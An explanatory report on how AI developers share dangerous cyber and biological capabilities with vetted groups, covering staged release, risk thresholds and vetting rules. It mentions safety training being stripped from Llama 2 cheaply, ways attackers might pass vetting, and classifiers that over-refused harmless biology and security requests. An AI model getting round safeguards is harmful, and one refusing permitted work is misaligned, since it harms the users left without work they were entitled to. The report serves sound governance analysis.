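# Sharing dangerous AI capabilities with trusted groups: vetting, random inspection and outside oversight

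## What tiered sharing is and why it is used

Tiered sharing gives different groups different levels of access to an AI capability, with stricter conditions at higher levels. Developers use it for dual-use capabilities, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or designing biological agents, which can serve protective or scientific work but also serious harm. It is a middle option between open release and a closed policy. Under open release, a developer publishes the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Under a closed policy, the developer withholds the dangerous ability from everyone outside the company, either by keeping the whole model in-house or by selling a version that blocks hazardous requests. Under tiered sharing, outsiders can use the ability if they accept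 certain conditions and the developer has vetted them by checking their identity, purpose, competence, security and obligations.

### One request, two kinds of user

Suppose a hospital's security team has patched a known flaw in its web server and wants to test the patch. The direct way is to write an exploit, a program that attacks through the flaw, and run it against the server. A criminal looking for hospitals that haven't patched the flaw needs the same program, and would ask an AI model for it in the same words. Shao (2026) explains in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that researchers often test a server by trying to break into it, so the restrictions that hinder attackers also block legitimate security work.

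A worked example in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how three levels of access treat a request for a demonstration exploit of a published flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. The general version of GPT-5.5 flags the conversation or declines, and may offer a harmless substitute such as a scanner that checks which version is installed. For a vetted user, the same model writes the exploit, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asks for an attack on a live server at a named address, GPT-5.5 declines even for the vetted user, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group, builds the attack and tests it on a local machine. Those two levels differed almost entirely in what they permitted, since OpenAI had trained the Cyber variant mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be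 much more capable.

Refusals of this kind come from safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model decline or block dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and running automated classifiers that look for suspicious activity. Neither safeguard can determine a user's intent, since a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from the code's owner or from someone who has stolen it.

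Defenders lose a lot when general models refuse security requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports figures from OpenAI's testing of a later generation of models. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to 1.5% of requests tied to advanced security work, while the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95%. The version for OpenAI's lower tier of vetted defenders responded to 2%, so members of that tier were hardly better off than the public for this kind of work. Better safeguards might one day distinguish a hospital's request from a criminal's, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* states that, to the company's knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough to release its most capable cyber models generally. If a developer cannot tell from the wording of a request who is asking, it can vet the person beforehand.

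### From GPT-2 to the programmes of 2026

The modern debate began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and withheld the larger versions for fear of fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release that followed. OpenAI published a model with 124 million parameters (weights) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Each gap gave the company time to watch for misuse of the smaller models before releasing a larger one.

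OpenAI found little evidence of misuse. People discussed it on public forums, but most lacked the skill to carry it out, and the discussion had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they could not see what state-backed groups were doing. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently rebuilt the model, and the Brown group published its version. OpenAI's team concluded that withholding a model it had already described was no longer workable, because motivated people could replicate the results. When outsiders can copy the work, staged release does little more than delay wider access.

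In a staged release, the whole public gets each model on the same day. Alongside its staged release, OpenAI ran a small tiered scheme that gave four research institutions, including Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, early access to the larger models to study misuse, detection and bias. They received the model under a non-commercial legal agreement, used it through a secure interface, or both. This tiered scheme looks more like the schemes of 2026 than the public release does.

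Shevlane (2022) set out the theory behind the idea in *Structured Access*. He pointed out that a trained model is both a file people can copy and a tool people can use, and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. He defined structured access as a controlled interaction with two sets of limits: use controls, which govern who may do what with the system, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding it to escape the use controls. Shevlane classed GPT-2's release as "selective disclosure" rather than structured access, because OpenAI chose which files to publish but had no control over them afterwards.

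His objection to selective disclosure was that there is no amount of "how to" information that lets a user achieve good ends but not bad ones. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that produced its replies, because the replies were often offensive. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the full system. Mistakes in publishing information are also permanent, because the giver cannot take it back and the recipient can easily pass it on.

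Hosted access avoids much of this. The model stays on computers run by the holder or an approved provider, and users send requests to it, usually through an API (a connection between one program and another). The holder can then monitor and limit use, change the rules or close an account. These controls depend on the weights staying on those computers. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form, planning to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

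For some years after that, the most capable models were hosted but open to nearly any paying customer. This changed in 2026 because of cybersecurity. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February. In April Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release and gave it to selected companies through Project Glasswing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). By November Google had joined them with Fairwind, which Shao describes as offering vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without its cyber guardrails. OpenAI's scheme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue level for defensive tasks such as analysing malware and a Red level for simulated attacks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels in October. Anthropic's general models block most cyber work.

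The tiers now differ in capability as well as permission. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws, and Shao reports that it beats the company's general model on most cyber tasks. Researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI first offered the model to a select group within the Red level.

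### Who takes part

The holder is the developer that controls the capability, and members are the organisations and people it admits to a restricted tier. Inspectors check whether members keep to the conditions of their access. A third-party overseer, independent of both the holder and the members, examines the whole scheme, including the holder's conduct, and can order changes if it has the authority.

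In today's programmes, the holder fills most of these roles itself. Under the current rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company decides on applications, requires most members to let it retain records of their use, and may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Proposals to divide these roles predate the programmes. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing their access. Shevlane acknowledged the criticism that structured access concentrates power in developers with commercial interests. He proposed placing their decisions under regulation or an outside body, which might run a shared repository of models and set the terms of access to each.

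Governments can override the holder's decisions about who gets access. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a US directive barring foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the administration let Anthropic restore one of them for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, and said this should not become the long-term default.

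Tiered sharing leaves out firms too small or obscure to prove who they are, researchers without an institution, organisations in ineligible countries, and the public, whose data sits on all of their systems. How many are left out depends on how widely the developer chooses to grant access. In April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was admitting about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," said Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, but any scheme with an admission test does this to some extent.

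Members' own customers fall in between. OpenAI lets companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike build its restricted models into security products. Anthropic allows an approved member's staff to run the model on a customer's behalf, provided the customer sees only the finished work, not the model's raw output. Without such limits, a member could end up passing access, outputs or weights to someone nobody has vetted, which is known as onward sharing.

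Tiered sharing can take two forms. In one, a company gives vetted customers access to its model, sets the terms and can cut them off. The American programmes of 2026 are of this kind. In the other, several developers share capabilities or safety findings with one another, so that each is the holder of its own systems and a member with respect to everyone else's. People often confuse the two because a developer's customers can include its rivals. Nolan names Google and Microsoft among the companies in Project Glasswing, for example, but Google was there to use Anthropic's model for defensive work, and Nolan does not mention Anthropic getting the use of Google's models in return. There is a limited precedent for sharing between developers from 2019, when the makers of GROVER, a text generator, discussed the findings of their study of possible attackers with OpenAI. Developers would find it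 much harder to agree to share access to their dangerous models, since each would be exposing its most valuable asset to a competitor.

### Five ways a scheme can fail

The wrong people can gain restricted access through a malicious applicant, a careless member, an insider, a thief or a government. A measure that stops one of these may do nothing to stop the others.

A malicious applicant uses a false name or a false account of their work to get access to the capability and misuse it. Vetting is the main defence, and its strength depends on who is applying. In their study of GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues sorted attackers into low-skilled individuals, people able to build tools such as spam software, and well-resourced groups with long-term aims, often backed by states. An identity check will turn away many low-skilled individuals, but a state could pass one by setting up a real company with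 real employees.

Careless members intend no harm, but they leave an access key in a public file or let a client try the tool. Rules that limit how long these mistakes last can help, such as Anthropic's requirement that members replace their keys at least every seven days.

Identity checks do not stop insiders, because an employee of a member or of the holder has a genuine login and a plausible reason to use it. Background checks and caps on the number of users leave fewer people who could misuse their access, but only monitoring what users do is likely to catch someone who does.

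Thieves can still steal a dangerous capability from a trusted organisation. Justin Beals, who runs the cybersecurity start-up Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that organisations cleared to use these tools "become high-value targets". Each new member gives thieves another target, so sharing a capability with more defenders makes it harder to keep safe. Stolen weights can do more lasting damage than a stolen login, because a holder can cancel a login within minutes of noticing the theft but cannot revoke a copy of the weights.

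In the last case, a government compels a member to hand over access, which can happen even if the member is honest, competent and unwilling. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed the risk that access "could be compelled", together with the legal environment in which the applicant operates, among the grounds for turning an applicant away. This is uncomfortable because it can exclude a blameless firm for where it is based, but no promise from the firm can remove the risk.

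### The case for open release

Open release has several advantages over a scheme with this many weak points. Anyone can examine a published model, so many more people can look for its faults than in a members-only scheme, and they can study its inner workings without permission from a company that might dislike the results. They can also adapt it to needs the developer never considered. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* gives the example of openly released language models that others may extend to languages with too few texts to train on from scratch. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software gets the same tool as a bank, and no holder, competitor or government can take it away. Restriction also does not always prevent much harm. It can reduce only the marginal risk, which is the harm that access adds beyond what people could already do with other available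 tools, and this risk shrinks as similar models spread. When OpenAI launched its restricted programme in February 2026, it expected many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon.

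## Deciding which capabilities to restrict

Most of what a capable model can do is harmless, so a holder usually restricts particular abilities and leaves the rest open to ordinary customers. To decide whether and how to restrict an ability, the holder describes how someone could misuse it, estimates the marginal risk, assigns a level of danger, chooses a restriction to match and sets a date for reviewing the decision. AI companies and biosecurity groups have published frameworks that cover some or all of these steps. These organizations largely agree on what makes an ability dangerous, but they agree much less on who should be allowed to use it.

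### Describing the misuse

A description of misuse has to be specific enough to test, unlike "the model could help terrorists." A testable description would be "the model could guide someone with a science degree through making a known pathogen." It specifies an attacker, a goal and a kind of help, so testers can check whether such a person gets further with the model than without it.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, lists misuse scenarios for eight types of tool. For example, someone could use a protein-engineering tool to make a toxin more harmful, or a genome-design tool to write sequences that evade the checks of companies that make DNA to order. The risk also depends on how likely an attacker is to succeed, so an assessor needs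 to know how weapons programmes work and where they get stuck. Many developers of biological tools have no access to that expertise.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five tests for whether an ability needs close tracking. First, there must be a plausible path from the ability to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Second, OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. Third, someone must have a realistic way to cause harm on that scale with it. Fourth, the harm must be "net new", meaning people could not cause it with older tools. Fifth, the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

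Three areas met OpenAI's criteria for tracking: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI stopped tracking political persuasion under the framework because it didn't meet the criteria. It also moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research because it cannot fully study them without classified information.

### Estimating marginal risk

An AI model adds far more danger when it finds flaws nobody knew about than when it writes an exploit that attackers can already download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure for assessing this added risk. The assessor identifies a threat, then asks how serious it already is without the model and how well existing defences cope. The assessor then examines the evidence that the model makes things worse, considers how easily defenders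 could deal with the extra risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to published studies of misuse, they found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added.

Their test was meant for open models, but it works for any form of access. The difficulty is choosing a baseline to compare the model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, in its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon, uses the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline counts everything AI has added since that year, whereas comparing a model with whatever people can get today counts only what its release adds.

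Both baselines can mislead. If every developer compares its model with the previous release, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total increase grows large. With a fixed baseline, a holder may keep restricting an ability that anyone can get by downloading a model. OpenAI deals with this by keeping the fixed baseline for its thresholds but allowing itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards. It must first find that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If the other developer has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would meet that last condition.

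### Assigning a level to a biological tool

NTI's framework assigns each tool one of four risk levels, based mainly on how much it could help with the listed kinds of misuse. Three factors can raise a tool's level. The first is training or validation on new experimental data, because a shortage of data holds back many dangerous applications. The second is the ability to produce working designs very different from anything in nature, especially if laboratory tests have confirmed them. The third is generality, since a tool that works across many organisms gives an attacker more options.

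The framework then crosses the risk level with the form of access. The full model means the code, training data and weights together.

| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
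| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Model of high-risk pathogen genomes, validated with new experiments on variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Hosted access lowers the entry requirement by one level because the host can watch for unusual use and refuse requests. A level 3 tool behind an API therefore has the same entry requirement as a level 2 tool that users can download. The checks on users range from an institutional email address at level 2 to project documents at level 4.

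The level 3 example shows how a developer might work through the framework. In gene therapy, doctors often use adeno-associated virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Many patients already have antibodies against the virus, which can stop the treatment from working, so a model that designs variants that evade those antibodies would be valuable. The developer starts with the misuse scenarios for viral tools and asks whether someone could use the model to help a dangerous virus evade immunity. The model's purpose is uncomfortably close to that, although the virus it works on is used in medicine.

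The developer then considers the three factors. The model proposes new variants, which counts towards a higher level, but it is unlikely to work on other viruses, which counts against it. If it also learned only from public data, it is the kind of model that Carter and Butchello place at level 3. A gene-therapy researcher who wants a copy must therefore be identifiable and legitimate, give a reason, and accept a licence that forbids onward sharing. To use the model through an API, the researcher does not need to give a reason. If the developer later retrained the model on many more viruses and tested its designs in a laboratory, the developer could no longer safely rely on the old level.

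These judgements don't follow a scoring rule. The general sequence model in the table is at level 2 even though it is highly generalisable, and the gene-therapy model is at level 3 even though it is narrow. Two careful developers could easily put the same tool at different levels. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that the field has no established practice for assigning levels, and offer their approach as a starting point.

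### Thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have a different problem, because one general model may help with thousands of tasks. They set thresholds based on what a model would enable a certain kind of person to do.

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar lower thresholds for biology. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is for helping people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and it covers only weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

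The higher thresholds concern new weapons. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that can run the whole process of making a biological threat through laboratory equipment without human help. Anthropic's threshold is met if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists to create a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

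Unlike NTI's levels, which determine who may use a tool, the company thresholds determine how much protection a model needs, and vetting users is only one way to provide it. OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument that malicious users won't cause severe harm: the model reliably refuses, monitoring catches them in time, or the people with access can be trusted. Anthropic's protections for its biological thresholds combine request filters with exemptions for trusted users. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic has committed to these protections whatever its competitors do, but is no longer bound by much of what it recommends for the industry.

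OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how a company decides that a model has crossed a capability threshold. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through both. These expert trials matter most because they came closest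 to the threshold's definition.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, delayed other parts for longer and then judged its new safeguards sufficient. It released the model broadly on 3 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), but at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI gave only to vetted defenders, had reached only the High level, Axios reported. The public could therefore use a Critical model with its most dangerous abilities blocked, while a High model with those abilities unlocked remained restricted. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of the framework was on its way.

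### A three-tier model for every AI system

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a single scheme to cover all AI systems. Tier 1 is for learning, with limited abilities, anonymous use and open weights. Tier 2 is for research and development, where users register and identify themselves as capability rises. Tier 3 is for the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations may use and nobody may download freely.

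They rate a system on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and safety record (S). Each rating points to a tier, and the highest one wins:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A modest model that can act for long periods without supervision therefore moves towards Tier 3 on autonomy alone. A developer also can't bring a powerful system down to Tier 1 by calling it educational. Toh and Jain add a second formula, in which permitted access narrows as capability, autonomy or consequences grow and widens with demonstrated safety. They give no values for it, so it works as a general principle but not as a way to calculate how much access to allow for a particular system.

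This scheme classifies the gene-therapy model less clearly than NTI's framework does. The model's research purpose puts it in at least Tier 2. Toh and Jain consider biological design a high-consequence field, which could raise the model to Tier 3, but they don't say how much the field alone should affect a system's tier. The difference matters because developers may publish some Tier 2 weights but no Tier 3 weights. Because the scheme takes the highest rating, one cautious assessor can also restrict a system that looks safe in every other respect. The scheme's main advantage is that an independent body would assign the tiers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic apply their thresholds to their own products. For a biological tool, NTI's table is currently more useful.

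### Removing the ability instead

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can't rely on vetting or monitoring. Training the model to refuse is a weak substitute. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. The developer can instead try to keep the model from developing the dangerous ability.

The Chinese company Moonshot took material about cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the change removed only about a sixth of the gain. The score probably still rose because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which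 Moonshot had good reason to keep improving. The weights became public on 4 November, and anyone with enough attack material and computing power can now try to train the missing knowledge back in.

Removal may work better where the dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from the rest. Before sharing datasets with developers of biological tools, one foundation in NTI's case studies removes sequences that match known pathogens and toxins. The tools can still learn from the remaining data. But a vaccine designer may need the removed sequences, and vetted access to a complete model is better for that researcher.

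### The cost of restricting too much

Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked. A classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, sent them to the less capable Opus 5 instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company's tests had shown Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities available nowhere else, which is a claim of high marginal risk. The classifier also redirected questions from people studying for a biology course or asking about their lab results.

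In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic found that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. If that is right, most of the original diversions prevented no harm. Anthropic argues that waiting for a precise filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for every user, including those with no interest in biology. Releasing a model with an imprecise filter is reasonable as long as the company improves the filter quickly, as Anthropic did here.

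The revision did little for professional biologists. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for drug development. In these fields, it is hardest to infer intent from the wording of a request. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a description of that work would resemble a dangerous request to any filter. A better classifier can help students with biology questions, but drug researchers need a separate access tier. Anthropic now offers one through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals models with more permissive biology safeguards.

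### What a restriction buys

In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI and Google have since built strong cyber models and restricted them too. But attackers need only one comparable model without restrictions, so the date that matters for them is when the first becomes available.

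Open-weight developers are the most likely source of a matching capability. Their best models now trail the leading closed ones by some months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's score rose from 33% to 81% in one generation despite an effort to hold it down. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that it led all open-weight models in a ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The test score suggests that a holder should plan for a lead of months, though it doesn't establish that Kimi can match Mythos Preview against real, well-defended systems.

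Restricting a capability to a trusted group is useful only to the extent that defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window". In cybersecurity, finding weaknesses is now easier than fixing them. The first 50 or so partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking the findings, telling the software's maintainers and getting patches out. If a member of the group finds a flaw but its customers install the patch only after a comparable model becomes public, those customers have gained nothing from the restriction in the meantime.

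Members therefore have to patch the flaws they find and get the patches installed, and holders have to help them. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches as well as to find flaws. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many of them suppliers of software that others depend on, so that one repair could protect many users. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the best cyber tools. The two hundred members can fix widely shared software but can't make the organisations that use it, such as hospitals, install the updates.

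Biological attacks are harder to defend against than software attacks, because nobody can vaccinate a population against a virus that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack with new biological weapons and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response. Such defences are likely to take longer to build than software patches, so a lead of a few months helps defenders less. That is a reason to restrict dangerous biological abilities earlier, and to keep the restriction as long as it makes an attack harder.

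### Setting a date for review

A sensible time for the first review is when the holder's lead is expected to end. For Mythos Preview, that would be December 2026, the earliest date in Anthropic's estimate. By then the holder should know whether a comparable model is freely available and how many of the flaws its members found still lack patches.

Reviews can also be too frequent. Anthropic's original policy called for new capability tests every three months. According to Anthropic's (2026) revision log, the company finished one round three days late and then moved to a six-month interval to avoid rushed tests that might underestimate a model. But circumstances can change before the next scheduled review. Between February and July 2026, the company issued five versions of the policy, one of which redefined its threshold for new biological weapons. A fixed date works best as a backstop, with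 an earlier review whenever a rival releases a comparable model, the holder retrains its own, or someone finds a new way to misuse it.

An early review may tighten the rules as well as relax them. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extended the company's restrictions to new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. A holder can also act on a forecast. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold.

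## Deciding who can be trusted with access

A holder that restricts a capability must still decide who may use it. It can't observe an applicant's intentions, so it looks for evidence that honest applicants can easily produce but attackers can't. The 2026 programmes require different documents, but nearly all their questions are about six things: who the applicant is, what they want the capability for, whether they can handle it, what they have done before, who controls them, and whom they work for.

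### Six things to check

Identity is the easiest of these to prove. An individual applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while Anthropic asks an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires whoever fills in the form to have authority to apply for the organisation. These checks stop impostors, anonymous users and banned users who return under a new name, but not an attacker who applies under their own name or a thief who takes over an approved account.

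Evidence of purpose is weaker, because anyone can write a plausible paragraph about their work. OpenAI requires a biology applicant's purpose to fit their institution's mission, which should catch a marketing agency that wants help with virology but not a dishonest virologist. Confirmation from someone else is harder to fake. For the riskiest biological tools, Carter and Butchello suggest contacting a second person at the institution who knows the project. Even an unconfirmed statement has some value, because the holder can later compare it with what the member does.

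Competence matters mainly because members can cause harm by accident. Someone who doesn't know how to isolate a test machine may let an exploit reach a live system. As evidence of competence, holders look for professional certificates, published research, credit for finding real flaws, or a test report with the client's details blacked out. But a serious attacker may meet this criterion better than an honest applicant, so skill should never count as evidence of good intentions.

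An applicant's record shows whether it existed and acted properly before it sought access. Anthropic expects a small security-testing firm to have at least a year of business registration and proof of work from the past 12 months, which rules out newly created front companies. For its higher tiers, Anthropic also requires each member to sign an attestation that it runs background checks on staff, so Anthropic depends on the employer to run the checks and act on the results. Background checks can't identify people who will offend for the first time, and a state can keep a front company running for a year.

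Ownership and jurisdiction affect who could force a member to hand over its access. A holder can look up a company's home country and owners, and check whether local law lets the government demand its passwords. The documents Anthropic tells organisations to prepare include a registration number but not a list of owners, and a company's owners can change after the holder admits it. Jurisdiction is also a crude criterion, because every firm in a country gets the same result. A European firm might point out that American law can compel American companies too.

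The last question is whom the applicant serves. An honest and skilled security firm may still pass what it learns to a client that uses it for attacks. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because of the higher risk that capabilities will be passed on or repurposed. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asks whether the applicant is a government entity or is working for one. A holder learns only about the clients an applicant discloses, and a firm can take on new ones after it is approved.

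### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

As of December 2026, Anthropic's programme had three tiers, each with access to its Mythos models and to recent Opus and Sonnet models. The tiers differed in which cyber safeguards Anthropic relaxed. A red team plays the attacker to test its own side's defences, and penetration testing means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
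|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, exploit development | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

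For Defense Access, applicants verify their identity, describe their security work, accept the terms and attest that they have some login controls in place. Anthropic can decide quickly because little of this takes time to check. This tier suits most operators of critical infrastructure. Running a power grid, for example, doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access.

Red Team Access requires more evidence, which varies with the applicant.

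| Applicant | Evidence for Red Team Access |
|---|---|
| A company's own red team | Proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid scheme for reporting flaws that has run for 12 months; the team's name, leader and rough size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test; and either certificates, public work or a redacted test report |
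| A security-testing firm | One of: a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws; authority to assign CVE numbers; full membership of FIRST, an association of incident-response teams; or a testing accreditation |
| A smaller testing firm with none of these | All of: a business registration at least a year old; public information about its services; two testers with certificates; and a recent statement of work, test report or client reference |
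| A government red team | The same as a company's own red team, without proof of a security programme |

The requirements for testing firms are uneven. A small firm has to produce four kinds of evidence, but it could skip all four by getting a CVE credit in its own name for finding one flaw. A skilled attacker could do the same. A CVE credit is good evidence of skill but not of honesty, so this route depends heavily on Anthropic's other checks. Anthropic warns that meeting one of these descriptions doesn't guarantee approval.

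Anthropic prefers evidence that it can look up independently, such as an entry in a public registry or a certificate on the issuer's own site. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The rule is sensible because applicants control their own profiles but not someone else's registry. It also lets Anthropic publish its requirements without making the evidence much easier to fake.

To qualify for Specialized Access, an organisation must show that it has authority to test systems of this importance and explain which activities it can't carry out with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application in depth together with the US government, which may know things about an applicant that no company could discover, such as whether a foreign intelligence service controls it. But this means a bank in another country needs the US government's cooperation to test its own systems with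 the model, and the bank's government may not like that. In October Anthropic said it was working with US officials to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad. It also moved existing members of Project Glasswing into this tier without requiring new approval for current models.

The October version of the programme's rules gave five grounds on which Anthropic might turn an organisation away:

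- Its main business isn't defensive.
- Anthropic can't confirm who it is or what it does.
- Its legal environment creates a risk of diversion or compelled access.
- Its customers are mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies.
- It doesn't meet the requirements of the tier it applied for.

The December version omits the list, so a firm that has an honest record but comes from a country that raises concerns can no longer see from the rules why it might fail. An organisation that is refused a higher tier can still receive a lower one if it qualifies, and anyone Anthropic refuses can reapply after seven days.

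Approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a separate approval for each service, and a named company officer must sign off. Approval also applies only to cybersecurity, so an approved penetration tester gets the same answers about biological viruses as any other customer.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier, although OpenAI has given some of them access to Red as an exception. Organisations need separate approval and stronger verification for Red, and a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, so in practice Daybreak has three levels.

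OpenAI's published criteria are less specific than Anthropic's. The company considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, but it doesn't say which certificates or registrations would be enough. This lets reviewers accept applicants who wouldn't fit any of Anthropic's categories, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether reviewers treat similar applicants alike. OpenAI does say that buying its products doesn't guarantee admission.

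In OpenAI's August 2026 test of advanced requests, such as getting round a login or combining several exploits, the response rate was 95.0% for Red members, 2.0% for Blue members and 1.5% for the public. The previous cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, responded to only 57.3%, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), so it refused even people who had passed the stricter vetting more than two times in five. The test did not measure whether the resulting code worked.

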